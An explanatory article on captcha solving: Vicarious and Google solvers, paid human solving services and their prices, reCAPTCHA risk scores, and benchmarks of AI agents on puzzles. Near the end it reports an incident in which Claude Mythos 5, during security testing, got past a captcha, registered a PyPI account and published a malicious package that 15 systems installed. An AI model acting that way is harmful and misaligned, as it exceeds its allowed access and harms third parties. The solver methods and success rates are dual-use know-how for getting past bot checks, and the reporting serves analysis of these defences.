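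Vicarious, an AI company in San Francisco, tried to reduce the need for data by building more knowledge about objects into the program. In October 2013 it announced that its software solved captchas 90 percent of the time (Popular Science, *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs*). It gave no technical details, and critics asked for a peer-reviewed paper, which the company eventually published (Live Science, *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*).

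That paper was George, Lehrach and colleagues' *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017). Their program models how objects in front of a background produce an image, and it represents each object's outline separately from its surface. To read a captcha, it looks for the arrangement of known letters that best explains the image. It can therefore learn a letter shown alone and still recognize it when a neighbouring letter covers part of it. It segments and recognizes letters at the same time, as the solvers of 2013 and 2014 did.

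The program learned to read reCAPTCHA from only five clean examples of each character, while a conventional network needed about 50,000 times as much data, in the form of real captcha strings. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one general model passed 66.6 percent of reCAPTCHA's tests, 64.4 percent of those from the supplier BotDetect, 57.4 percent of Yahoo's and 57.1 percent of PayPal's. When the researchers adapted the model to one style, it passed up to 90 percent. People passed reCAPTCHA 87.4 percent of the time, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular 'I Am Not a Robot' Tests* (2017).

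Dileep George, a co-founder of Vicarious, argued in WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017) that slight changes to a captcha could stop earlier attacks. Vicarious showed that networks trained on captchas did much worse when the letters were a little further apart, a change that makes the test easier for people. The company's own program was hardly affected. A website could therefore still disrupt a conventional solver by redesigning its test, but only until the attacker retrained the solver on new images.

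Attackers can also generate those images themselves. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) describes networks trained only on captchas drawn by the researchers' own software. Nobody has to be paid to label such images, because the software records which letters it draws. The networks were fast and very accurate, but they became unreliable when an image differed from the software's imitation of the captcha style, so someone still had to write a good imitation for each test.

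In 2018 computer scientists in China and Britain automated that step as well. Their system learns to imitate a website's captchas, trains a basic solver on the imitations, and then refines the solver with a small number of labelled real images. They tried it on 33 kinds of text captcha, 11 of which were in use at 32 of the 50 most popular websites. It did significantly better than four earlier solvers and broke some captchas that the others could not. When a website redesigned its captcha, an attacker now needed a small batch of new labels and some computing time, but little or no new programming.

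### The "win-win" prediction

In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues predicted that a captcha would either keep programs out or lead someone to solve a useful AI problem. In 2014, Bursztein and colleagues thought the second had happened, because programs could now read distorted text well. They were right that the problem had been solved, but the strongest result came from work that had little to do with captchas.

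Google built its network to reduce the cost of making maps. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that it had transcribed close to 100 million house numbers worldwide, and that it needed less than an hour to read all those photographed in France. Hired operators had typed the answers for its training images. The researchers later tried the network on reCAPTCHA to see whether it worked on other kinds of text, and it broke the test.

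Most attacks aimed at captchas contributed less to machine reading. Counting pixels and looking for closed loops worked on the arcs in Microsoft's captchas but did not help machines read text in general. Bursztein and colleagues' solver was more general, but they noted that deep networks had equalled or beaten it in their own experiments.

The Vicarious program fits the prediction best. The company wanted to build a general vision system and chose captchas as its first public benchmark. A robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, later acquired its business. But when Vicarious announced its first results in October 2013, its software couldn't read the Street View numerals that Google had just added to reCAPTCHA. Two months later, Google's researchers published a network that could read house numbers.

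Even the special argument for reCAPTCHA, that any solver would help to digitize books, no longer applied. Google's network achieved its 99.8 percent accuracy on text that a computer had distorted, not on scans that other software had failed to read. reCAPTCHA's clearest benefit was the 440 million words that people transcribed in its first year, when the test still worked.

### When programs overtook people

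Programs had matched or overtaken people at reading single characters by 2005. The best date for when they overtook people on whole text captchas is December 2013, when Google's network read reCAPTCHA words more accurately than people had in any of the large measurements. This date is less certain than the 2005 one, because nobody gave people and the network the same images. It also applies only to a solver with millions of training examples. In 2017, the best program trained on just a few clean examples of each letter was still about 21 percentage points less accurate than people on reCAPTCHA.

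Cost had stopped protecting text captchas much earlier, when Chellapilla and Simard's solver broke six commercial tests in 2004. For about nine years after that, people were still better than programs at reading whole captchas, but a program could often pass for less than it cost to hire a person.

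## Paying people to solve captchas: the market price of a pass

The comparison between programs and hired people has so far used a single estimate, 2 cents per answer at American wages. By 2010 an abuser could buy answers for a tenth of a cent each from solving services, businesses that sell captcha answers. Most of these services employed people to type the answers.

### How a solving service works

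*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) traced one order through the market. A customer used a program that opened Gmail accounts in bulk. When Google showed it a captcha, the program sent the image to a service called DeCaptcher, which charged $2 per 1,000 answers. DeCaptcher passed the image to another website, PixProfit, where workers earned $1 per 1,000. A worker typed the letters, the answer went back the same way, and the program entered it to finish the registration. DeCaptcher typically took about 17 seconds to answer.

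Google's captcha worked as designed here, because a human read it. No test that only checks whether a human has answered can stop this trade. A shorter time limit doesn't help much either. Stefan Savage, one of Motoyama's co-authors, explained in a reader's comment at the security news site Krebs on Security (2012) that a signal needs only about 0.2 seconds to travel from the American West Coast to China and back, far less than the ordinary variation in how fast people type.

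According to a popular rumour, spammers got their answers for free by making visitors to pornographic websites solve captchas copied from elsewhere. Savage doubted that anyone did this on a large scale. A million answers were worth about $1,000, while the owner of such a website could sell a million visits for $2,000 to $3,000.

### The market in 2009 and 2010

Motoyama's team studied the services both as customers and as workers. As customers, they collected about 7,500 captchas from each of 25 popular websites, added some from reCAPTCHA, and sent one captcha to eight services every five minutes for up to four months. They never used the answers on the websites. As workers, they signed up with two services. To avoid helping spammers, they sent each captcha they received back to the same service as paying customers, so that someone who would probably have solved it anyway did. They also interviewed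 the owner of a mid-priced service, whom they called Mr. E.

Pay for solving captchas fell fast. In 2007, job advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per 1,000 captchas. A typical offer was $1.50 by the middle of 2008, $1 a year later and 75 cents in 2010, when some workers accepted 50 cents. Anyone who can read and type can do the work, so employers moved it from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers commonly paid $2 per 1,000 answers, and the cheapest services charged $1.

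A few services still charged $5 to $20. Some of them paid the makers of spamming software to support only their service, which kept customers from using cheaper rivals until independent programmers wrote plug-ins for those rivals. Two of the expensive services closed during the study. Mr. E said half of his revenue was profit, so prices had room to fall further.

Paying more didn't reliably buy better answers. Seven of the eight services were right 86 to 90 percent of the time. The least accurate was right 80 percent of the time and charged $6.50 per 1,000. These rates are approximate because the researchers treated the most common answer to each image as correct, and a check by hand showed that it was wrong for about 8 percent of images. The typical answer took 14 seconds. One of the $1 services took 9.6 seconds, almost as fast as the $20 service at 9.4, although the researchers had offered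 the $1 service slightly more for priority.

The services could also handle large orders. The biggest, Antigate, answered 27 to 41 captchas a second without reaching its limit, which implied that at least 400 to 500 people were working. Two others managed about 15 a second. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the industry could solve on the order of a million captchas a day. That seems cautious, since Antigate alone would solve 2.3 million a day at 27 a second.

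At busy hours, customers bid against each other for workers. DeCaptcher rejected many requests at its base price of $2. One afternoon it solved 8 captchas a second for the researchers at that price, and 18 a second a few minutes later when they offered $5.

The workers could also learn new kinds of test. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a captcha that asked people to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Five weeks later DeCaptcher offered answers to it for $4 per 1,000, twice its usual price. It solved only 46.5 percent of them, typically in 39 seconds, but the extra cost was modest for a customer who could try again.

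### Who typed the answers

To find out where the workers lived, Motoyama's team made captchas that showed number words in 21 languages and asked for the digits. Across six services, workers solved 39 percent of those in English, 35 percent in simplified Chinese and 9 percent in Russian. The team included Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, as a control. Workers at the $20 service solved two of the Klingon captchas, so they may have worked out how the team built the puzzles.

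Another captcha asked workers, in 14 languages, to enter the current time. Most retyped the instruction, but 1,583 gave a time, and 78 percent of those times matched China's time zone.

Service owners' accounts are less reliable. The owner of the service Captchabot told Krebs on Security (2010) that most of its workers lived in Belarus. In the language test earlier that year, Captchabot's workers had solved 69 percent of the simplified Chinese captchas and only 11 percent of the Russian ones. The workforce may have changed by then, but a large share of it had evidently been Chinese.

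Antigate's website for workers, KolotiBablo, published the earnings of its 100 best-paid workers. These workers averaged $106.31 a month at the beginning of December 2009 and $47.32 a month later, after the company cut its bonuses. At 50 cents per 1,000, a worker has to solve about 95,000 captchas to earn $47.32. At six a minute, that takes more than eight hours every day of the month. Motoyama and colleagues compared these earnings with the pay of low-income textile workers in Asia.

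In 2012 KolotiBablo promised workers between 35 cents and $1 per 1,000 captchas. Krebs on Security calculated that someone who solved six a minute for eight hours would earn between about $1 and $2.88 a day.

### Why services hired people when programs could read

Motoyama and colleagues found that automatic solvers had only a niche in the market, although programs had been able to pass commercial captchas since 2004 and cost very little to run. A popular forum-spamming program, which sold for $540, came with its own solvers for several message boards. The boards changed their captchas in response, and in August 2009 the program's author added a connection to two services that used human solvers.

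The main obstacle to automated solving was the cost of development. Suppose a service pays $10,000 for a solver with a 30 percent success rate, and could otherwise hire workers at 50 cents per 1,000 answers. Each correct answer from the solver saves 0.05 cent in wages, so the service needs 20 million correct answers, and more than 65 million attempts, to recover the $10,000.

Websites could react before that. A solver for reCAPTCHA became public in December 2009, and reCAPTCHA had changed its images by late January. If the whole industry solved a million captchas a day, it would take more than six weeks to reach 20 million answers for even the most popular target, Microsoft's captcha, which made up 26 and 43 percent of what the researchers received at the two services where they worked. A solver also fails often, so a website's operators can see the overall success rate drop and know that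 they need a new test. Mr. E had tried automatic solving and called it "a big waste of time".

Running the reCAPTCHA solver wasn't even clearly cheaper than paying people. When set to run at about human speed, it took 12 seconds per attempt and succeeded 17 percent of the time. At the 8 cents an hour assumed earlier for a computer, that comes to about 0.16 cent per pass, more than the cheapest services charged for a human answer. Bursztein and colleagues' general solver of 2014 was cheaper, at less than 0.1 cent per pass on most tests.

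Motoyama and colleagues therefore judged that careful website owners had largely won the contest against automatic solvers. This qualifies the claim that cost stopped protecting text captchas in 2004, because a solver's owner could rarely count on using it long enough to recover the cost of writing it. Websites that never changed their captchas didn't have this protection. Some services combined automatic and human solving. Captchabot's owner said its workers received only the images its program could not solve.

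### The price of a captcha in a spam message

At the earlier estimate of 2 cents per answer, a captcha at sign-up added about 0.002 cent to the cost of each spam message, and spammers earned at least about 0.0025 cent per message. Chellapilla and colleagues noted in 2005 that many spammers earned five to ten times that minimum, so these spammers would have kept 84 to 92 percent of their income after paying for captchas.

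A daily limit on messages hardly changes this. Goodman and Rounthwaite showed that a spammer under a lower limit needs more accounts at once, but each account lasts longer, so one solved captcha still allows about 1,000 messages.

The minimum of 0.0025 cent was only approximate. Goodman and Rounthwaite collected press reports on the spam business, in which one spammer was apparently willing to accept as little as 0.00125 cent per message. Motoyama and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.001 cent for medicine advertisements. At 2 cents per captcha, both kinds of spam would lose money. The table shows what happened as answers became cheaper, assuming an account still lasts for 1,000 messages.

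| Price of one answer | Cost per message | Share of income at 0.0025 cent per message | Share of income at 0.001 cent per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents (estimate at American wages, 2004) | 0.002 cent | 80% | 200% |
| 1 cent (high end of workers' pay, 2007) | 0.001 cent | 40% | 100% |
| 0.2 cent (common price, 2010) | 0.0002 cent | 8% | 20% |
| 0.1 cent (lowest price, 2010) | 0.0001 cent | 4% | 10% |

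In the last row, the medicine spammer recovers the price of the captcha after about 100 messages. If every typist had earned an American wage of $10 an hour, it would have taken 2,000 messages, twice as many as the account can be expected to send, and the captcha would have kept this spammer out. It failed because the work moved to poorer countries, not because programs learned to read. The estimate of 0.001 cent per message comes from a single study of spam sent without a webmail account. Webmail gets through to more people, so spammers who used it probably earned more and spent an even smaller share of their income on captchas.

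Asking for more captchas no longer helped much either. At 0.1 cent per answer, the cost of Goodman and Rounthwaite's ten-captcha scheme falls from 0.012 to 0.0006 cent per message, about a quarter of what the lowest-earning spammer in their main estimate made per message.

### The case for a small cost

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a captcha should be judged by comparing the market price of an answer with the value of what the captcha protects. A million answers cost as little as $1,000, so a captcha can't keep determined abusers out. But it reduces every abuser's profit by the price of an answer, which deters anyone who would have earned less than that. They thought this might be enough on its own to protect a little-read blog.

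Krebs was more pessimistic in 2012, writing that captchas would remain ineffective as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day. Savage replied in the comments that a captcha was meant to be a filter, not a perfect defence. It removes abusers with inefficient businesses, so a website can save its more expensive checks, such as a code sent to a mobile phone, for far fewer cases.

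Motoyama and colleagues put the best time for the expensive check at the point where the abuser breaks even. For the medicine spammer who pays 0.1 cent per captcha, that is the hundredth message. A provider that demands a phone code just before then makes the account unprofitable, and people who send only a few messages never have to enter one. If the price of an answer falls to 0.04 cent, the check has to come by the fortieth message, and more ordinary users will face it.

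Similarly, by 2010 Google was asking for a phone code after several sign-ups from the same network address. Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, but Motoyama and colleagues heard that they had since become hard to find at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, and the phone code was presumably the main cause. Captchas, which cost $1 to $2 per 1,000 to solve, had evidently not made accounts scarce by themselves.

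It is harder to establish how much abuse this small cost prevents, because abusers who stay away leave no records. When answers cost about 0.2 cent, the computer scientist Edward Felten asked whether a fee of that size deters enough bad behaviour in *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre. He thought the data to answer this might not exist. Mr. E said that five to ten of the service's thousands of customers generated 75 percent of its traffic. That would fit a market where only efficient abusers survive, but many ordinary businesses also depend on a few large customers.

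Felten also noted that honest users might like to buy answers. Someone who encounters two or three captchas a week could pay to have them all solved for about 25 cents a year. If a government managed to suppress the services, it would also prevent these harmless purchases.

The researcher Rick Wash replied to Felten with a more damaging objection to the filter. A screening test works if making it harder burdens abusers more than honest users, because some level of difficulty will then keep the abusers out. Wash argued that once abusers hire people, a harder test burdens both groups equally, so no level of difficulty will work.

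Measured in money, a captcha burdens honest users more than abusers. Someone whose time is worth $10 an hour spends almost 4 cents' worth of it on a captcha that takes 13.5 seconds, while an abuser buys the same answer for 0.1 or 0.2 cent. Doubling the time the test takes costs the user another 4 cents' worth of time and the abuser perhaps another 0.1 or 0.2 cent. When labour is this cheap, an easy captcha is therefore the better choice, because it wastes less of users' time and still costs the abuser something.

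### Prices since 2010

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Your Website?*, compared five captcha-solving services. The services charged between 40 cents and $1.39 per 1,000 text captchas, and between 60 cents and $3.99 per 1,000 of the picture tests that had replaced them on many websites. One service paid its workers 26 cents per 1,000 text captchas and $1 per 1,000 picture tests, so pay for solving text captchas had roughly halved since 2010.

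The cheapest of the five advertised that it used only software. Jin and colleagues believed the claim because the service's answers came faster and at steadier intervals than those of its rivals. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on text captchas and more than 80 percent on most of the others. Software now set the price of a pass on a text captcha, as Chellapilla and Simard had expected in 2004, though that price was less than half the 2010 human price of $1 rather than hundreds of times lower.

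*ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) gives a stable price of $1 to $4 per 1,000 human answers to current tests. This is close to what customers paid in 2010, although the tests have changed completely. The paper proposes to stop the trade by tying each answer to the device that requested it and using a heat-sensing camera to check that someone is sitting at that device, so that the system tests where the person is as well as whether a person answered.

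The trade has since grown. A million answers a day at $1 to $2 per 1,000 would have brought in less than $1 million a year, while *Broken Gates* (2026) cites an estimate of $4.8 million to $128.1 million. *C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examined what the answers were for, recording 425,257 attacks on captchas at 1,417 websites in 92 days. Buyers wanted tickets to a Taylor Swift concert in Brazil, appointments at a Spanish visa office in China, and payouts from lawsuits they had no part in.

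Recent AI models are not always cheaper than human solvers. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates the expected cost of a pass with commercial models at less than 10 cents for the kinds of captcha they solve well, and ten to a hundred times more for six harder kinds. A human answer costs 0.1 to 0.4 cent, so a model that costs 1 cent per pass is still more expensive than a person.

Software that runs on the abuser's own computer avoids the fees. *Robot Visions*, a paper from September 2026, describes a solver of this kind that passed Google's picture test in 92.6 percent of sessions, at 81 seconds per session. The paper counts the solver's cost as zero. If the computer costs 8 cents an hour and does nothing else in that time, 1,000 passes cost about $1.94, which is within the range that human solvers charge.

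## Since 2014: picture puzzles, risk scores and AI agents

Google stopped relying on distorted text in December 2014, a year after its own network had read 99.8 percent of reCAPTCHA's hardest words. Most visitors to websites using reCAPTCHA now saw a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". A program can tick a box as easily as a person can, so Google judged visitors mainly by what it could observe about their browsers and behaviour.

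### A checkbox and a hidden score

The new test works roughly like this:

1. Code on the page collects information about the visit, such as the type of browser, cookies from earlier browsing and the way the visitor moves the mouse.
2. Google's servers turn this into a risk score, an estimate of how likely the visitor is to be a program.
3. If the risk looks low, the visitor can continue. Otherwise the visitor has to solve a picture puzzle, usually a grid of nine or sixteen squares, by selecting every square that shows, for example, a traffic light.

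In 2018 Google released a version that never shows a puzzle. It gives the website a score between 0 and 1 for each visit, and the website decides whether to let the visitor through, ask for more proof or refuse.

With the checkbox, the puzzle became only part of the test. Let *d* be the share of programs that the score sends to the puzzle, and *s* the success rate of their solver. A program then gets through with probability

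(1 − *d*) + *ds*

If the score catches 80 percent of programs and the solver passes 85 percent of puzzles, programs get through on 88 percent of their visits. Even without a solver, they would get through on 20 percent.

The score also lets a website use harder puzzles, because fewer people have to solve them. If it wrongly sends 5 percent of people to a puzzle that they pass 81 percent of the time, about 99 percent of people still get through at the first try, although the puzzle alone would miss the 2005 target of 90 percent. The few people whose browsers look unusual have to solve the puzzles, and they may face them on every website they visit.

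A risk score is not a captcha as von Ahn and colleagues defined it in 2003, because Google keeps its scoring secret and a program with a good score hasn't necessarily solved a hard AI problem. Scoring also requires personal data that the older tests didn't need. The United Nations University lists browsing history among the data reCAPTCHA collects.

### Programs that found the traffic lights

The picture grids relied on everyday objects being harder for programs to recognize than letters. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis described a program that solved 70.78 percent of reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles in about 19 seconds each. A solver described in 2021 used object detection, in which a network locates and names each object in a picture, and solved 83.25 percent in about 20 seconds each. At 8 cents an hour for a computer, each pass would cost about 0.05 cent, slightly less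 than the cheapest solving service charged for picture tests in 2023.

In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) retrained a freely available object detector on the kinds of object in Google's picture puzzles. The detector passed every time, and needed about as many puzzles as people did. They also found that cookies and browsing history strongly affected Google's decisions, so the detector's success didn't depend only on the pictures.

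### People against published solvers

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) measured how well people handle such tests in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*. They had 1,400 people solve ten captchas each. Some participants knew that the study was about captchas, while others encountered the tests while creating an account. The researchers compared the results with times and success rates published by other researchers for automated solvers.

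| Test | People, seconds | People, success rate | Programs, seconds | Programs, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1 to 4.9 | 71 to 85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA picture grid | 15 to 26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha picture grid | 18 to 32 | 71 to 81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| GeeTest sliding puzzle | 28 to 30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| Distorted text | 9 to 15.3 | 50 to 84% | less than 1 | 99.8% |

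Programs succeeded more often than people wherever there are figures for both, and they were faster on everything except reCAPTCHA's picture grid, where their time fell within the human range. A program took about 21 seconds to pass that grid and 15 to pass the one from hCaptcha, a rival supplier. At 8 cents an hour, a pass cost 0.046 cent on reCAPTCHA's grid and 0.034 cent on hCaptcha's.

The comparison is weakened because the solver figures come from separate studies, often with older images, so people and programs didn't take the same tests. But the gaps for distorted text and hCaptcha are large enough that different images are unlikely to reverse them. In the checkbox row, people's failure rate of 15 to 29 percent presumably reflects Google's risk score rather than any difficulty clicking the box.

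Such tests also drive customers away from websites. In one case study that UNU cites, the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48 to 64 percent after the website replaced its captcha with invisible checks.

### Models that nobody trained for the puzzle

All these solvers needed a programmer, and usually labelled images, for each kind of test. The market of 2010 showed that this development cost protected websites more than the cost of running a solver did. AI agents threaten this protection because they can, in principle, attempt a puzzle they have never seen, at no development cost to the user. An agent is a general model, trained on text and pictures, that operates a browser. It receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a drag, and repeats this until it finishes the task.

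In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well this worked. They collected 225 puzzles of 20 kinds, including counting dice, clicking icons in a given order, rotating an object and fitting a piece into a picture. They left out distorted text and simple image sorting because ordinary recognition programs could already solve those. Human designers or an image-generating model drew the pictures, and people supplied the correct answers.

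People solved 93.3 percent of the puzzles. Nine models, all using the same browser software, then attempted one puzzle of each kind. The last column of the table shows the cost per solved puzzle, assuming 20 puzzles per run.

| Model | Success rate | Cost of the run | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 40% | $66.40 | $8.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | $16.70 | $3.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | $18.10 | $3.62 |
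| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | $18.70 | $4.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | $7.30 | $1.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15% | $9.30 | $3.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | $21.90 | $10.95 |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | $25.80 | $22.63 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5% | $94.60 | $94.60 |

These costs are rough. With 20 puzzles, a success rate of 40 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 19 to 64 percent. The success rates are also inconsistent in places with a second table by Luo and colleagues, which lists the kinds of puzzle each model solved. In that table, o3 solved seven kinds, which would make its cost $9.49 per puzzle, and o1 solved five, which would reduce its cost to $18.92.

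Even with both corrections, an abuser in 2025 had no economic reason to use these agents. Hired people cost at most about 0.4 cent per answer for the tests in common use, and the lowest cost in the table is more than 450 times that.

Luo and colleagues also asked people and models how many steps a puzzle takes. For one that involved clicking four icons in order, a person counted three steps: find the order, click the icons and submit. OpenAI's o3 listed five for a similar puzzle, including holding the order in memory and checking the screen after every click. Luo and colleagues saw this as a general tendency to split tasks too finely. If so, it would be expensive, because whoever runs an agent pays for every screenshot it processes and every line of reasoning it writes.

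### Agents on Google's own test

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports a test of AI agents on Google's reCAPTCHA demonstration page, which showed a picture puzzle every time. In 75 trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 percent and GPT-5 28 percent. Roundtable sells a system for telling people from programs, so it has an interest in showing that older tests are weak.

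The instructions allowed up to five puzzles per trial, and the agents often attempted more. Their success rates on single puzzles were much lower:

| Kind of puzzle | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine fixed pictures | 47.1% | 56.3% | 22.7% |
| Nine pictures, some replaced after a click | 21.2% | 13.3% | 2.1% |
| One picture cut into sixteen squares | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

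Repeated tries explain much of the difference. If each try is independent, a program that solves one puzzle in five has a 67 percent chance of solving at least one of five puzzles. A live website that offers another puzzle after a failure can therefore let through an agent that usually fails.

When pictures were replaced, the agents often treated the new images as a sign of error and started undoing correct clicks. When an object such as a motorcycle spread over several squares, they nearly always selected a rectangle instead of following its outline. Roundtable's researchers themselves found these puzzles easier than the others, though they didn't test other people. GPT-5 scored lowest, mainly because it reasoned for so long and changed its selections so often that puzzles expired.

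A year earlier, Plesner's retrained detector had passed the same type of test every time, so the agents' failures showed a limit of general models rather than of all software.

### Ninety percent, under easy conditions

*HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ten kinds of puzzle, ranging from reading distorted text to aligning sliders, swapping misplaced tiles and clicking icons in order. Each agent worked in a simulated web page and had up to 20 minutes per puzzle.

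Song and colleagues changed the conditions in three ways. They placed the puzzle in an ordinary web page, sometimes with misleading buttons. They made five kinds of puzzle harder, for example by requiring a more exact slider position or by swapping two pairs of tiles instead of one. For eight kinds, they also checked the record of the agent's actions. A correct slider position then counted only if the agent had dragged the slider continuously, and a restored picture counted only if every swap had been legal.

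All figures in the table are success rates in percent. The last two columns show averages for the same kinds of puzzle before and after the change.

| Model | Plain page, ten kinds | Distracting page, ten kinds | Harder puzzles, five kinds | Actions checked, eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 97.8 → 62.0 | 88.0 → 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 73.7 → 24.0 | 71.3 → 45.0 |
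| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 79.2 → 37.0 | 65.8 → 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 47.0 → 9.0 | 51.0 → 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 32.6 → 6.0 | 29.6 → 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 → 10.0 | 11.9 → 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 15.6 → 4.0 | 10.3 → 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 0.7 → 2.5 |

Distorted text was the easiest kind, and four of the eight models read all of it correctly on a plain page. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score, still averaged about 89 percent on the other nine kinds. It was weaker at clicking icons in order (55.5 percent) and at rearranging pieces on a small board to form a line of five (63 percent).

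The best agent's score rose from 40 percent in *Open CaptchaWorld* to 90 percent in *HLL* about a year later. The puzzles differed, so the scores don't measure progress exactly, but the improvement seems clear. Comparing these agents with people is harder, because Song and colleagues report no human scores. They also report no costs, so the cost per pass can't be calculated.

Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. GPT-5.4 aligned 68.5 percent of sliders on a plain page and 100 percent on a distracting one. Qwen-Max never completed the task of clicking objects in a photograph in order, yet it succeeded 20 percent of the time when the software also checked its actions. An extra requirement can't make a puzzle easier, so chance or a difference between the batches of tests must explain the higher score. The strongest models' sharp drops are less likely to be due to chance,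 because they occur across most kinds of puzzle.

Even Qwen-Max's 9.4 percent success rate is 940 times the old limit of one success in 10,000. But that limit was based on attempts being nearly free, and an agent may need many screenshots and several minutes for one attempt.

### Recognizing a target without hitting it

The agents' mistakes in *HLL* varied with the strength of the model. Weak models misread the picture. Mid-ranked models often identified the right target but then clicked or dragged to the wrong place. The strongest models mainly lost track of longer sequences of actions.

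Pogorelec (2026) reports in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* that two researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences found the same gap between recognizing and locating. One of their puzzles filled the screen with coloured rings and asked for the one with a gap. The models mostly failed, although one correctly described its target as a cyan ring in the lower central area. In another puzzle, with nine numbered squares, the model Grok found the insects but misnumbered square 4 as 5, and once answered "10".

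A likely reason is that general models learn mostly from pictures paired with text. A description might say that a ring is near the bottom of a picture, but it seldom gives the ring's coordinates, which a model has to produce to within a few pixels to click on it. Earlier solvers didn't have this difficulty because their programmers either trained them to locate things, as with the object detectors, or wrote code to measure distances.

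The difference was large on the Bern researchers' third puzzle, which asked the user to turn the centre of a photograph until it matched the surrounding ring. A short script using methods that predate modern neural networks solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and solved seven. GPT-4o and Grok solved one each, about as many as random guessing among the eight possible positions would. At 8 cents an hour, the script could solve about 75,000 of these puzzles for one cent.

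With access to the script, GPT-4o and Grok passed on its answers and solved all ten puzzles. Gemini solved only eight because it sometimes rejected a correct answer. On one slightly crooked puzzle, the best match was at about 129 degrees, but the website accepted only steps of 45 degrees, so the script rightly chose 135. Gemini rejected that answer as still looking wrong and changed it. Ten puzzles are too few for precise success rates, but they show that Gemini's failures came from the model rather than the difficulty of the task.

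The websites that use these puzzles also lack a risk score, because many of their visitors switch off JavaScript, the code that runs inside a web page, to avoid tracking. Without it, a website can't observe mouse movements or the timing of clicks. The puzzle therefore has to keep programs out by itself, but a laptop can solve the rotating photograph more than 160 times a second.

### A strong model and an odd shape

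In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the test environment had been connected by mistake. In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software for the Python programming language. It first had to register an account, and Capelouto (2026) reports in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* that the captcha stumped it.

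Anthropic released a 1,022-page transcript of the model's reasoning. Hundreds of those pages concern captchas, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*. The model easily read one image of five characters. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a press account of another puzzle, which asked for the shape that didn't match the others. The model repeatedly went over the same images, doubted each conclusion and took so long that the puzzle expired. At one point it failed to detect that the captcha had opened in a new window.

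Writing the attack code had been easier for Mythos 5 than identifying a shape. Code is text, and a model can run it, read the error message and correct it. But when a model misjudges a shape, more reasoning based on the same mistaken impression may not help, and a captcha usually shows only that the answer was wrong.

The captcha did not stop the attack. Mythos 5 eventually registered an account and published three versions of the package, and 15 systems installed it. This was one run, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate. But it shows that an agent that keeps trying can eventually get past a test it handles badly, at least when nobody limits its time or budget.

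Schneier also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in 2026, completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a game that parodies captchas. "It's hard to know what to believe right now," he wrote. The game is also a poor way to tell people from machines, since one reader with years of experience in biology got stuck on level 4, where players had to identify vegetables. Neither *Open CaptchaWorld* nor *HLL* includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

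### Failures that are likely to disappear

Most of the failures above look temporary. Wrong coordinates, rectangular selections and slow reasoning are faults of particular models and browser software, and specialized programs had already solved several of the same kinds of puzzle. When the Bern researchers switched on Grok's reasoning mode, its results on the insect puzzle went from nearly useless to nearly perfect. A model that can't solve a puzzle itself can also call a program that can, as GPT-4o and Grok did with the rotating photograph.

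Combining the two approaches also reduces the cost. In *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, Schneier (2026) drew attention to a solver that pairs a fast, trained detector with a slower general model. The detector handles the pictures it classifies with high confidence, and the general model handles the rest. Each of the general model's answers becomes a training example for the detector, so the cheap detector takes on more and more of the work. With an ordinary agent, the hundredth puzzle of a kind costs as much to solve as the first.

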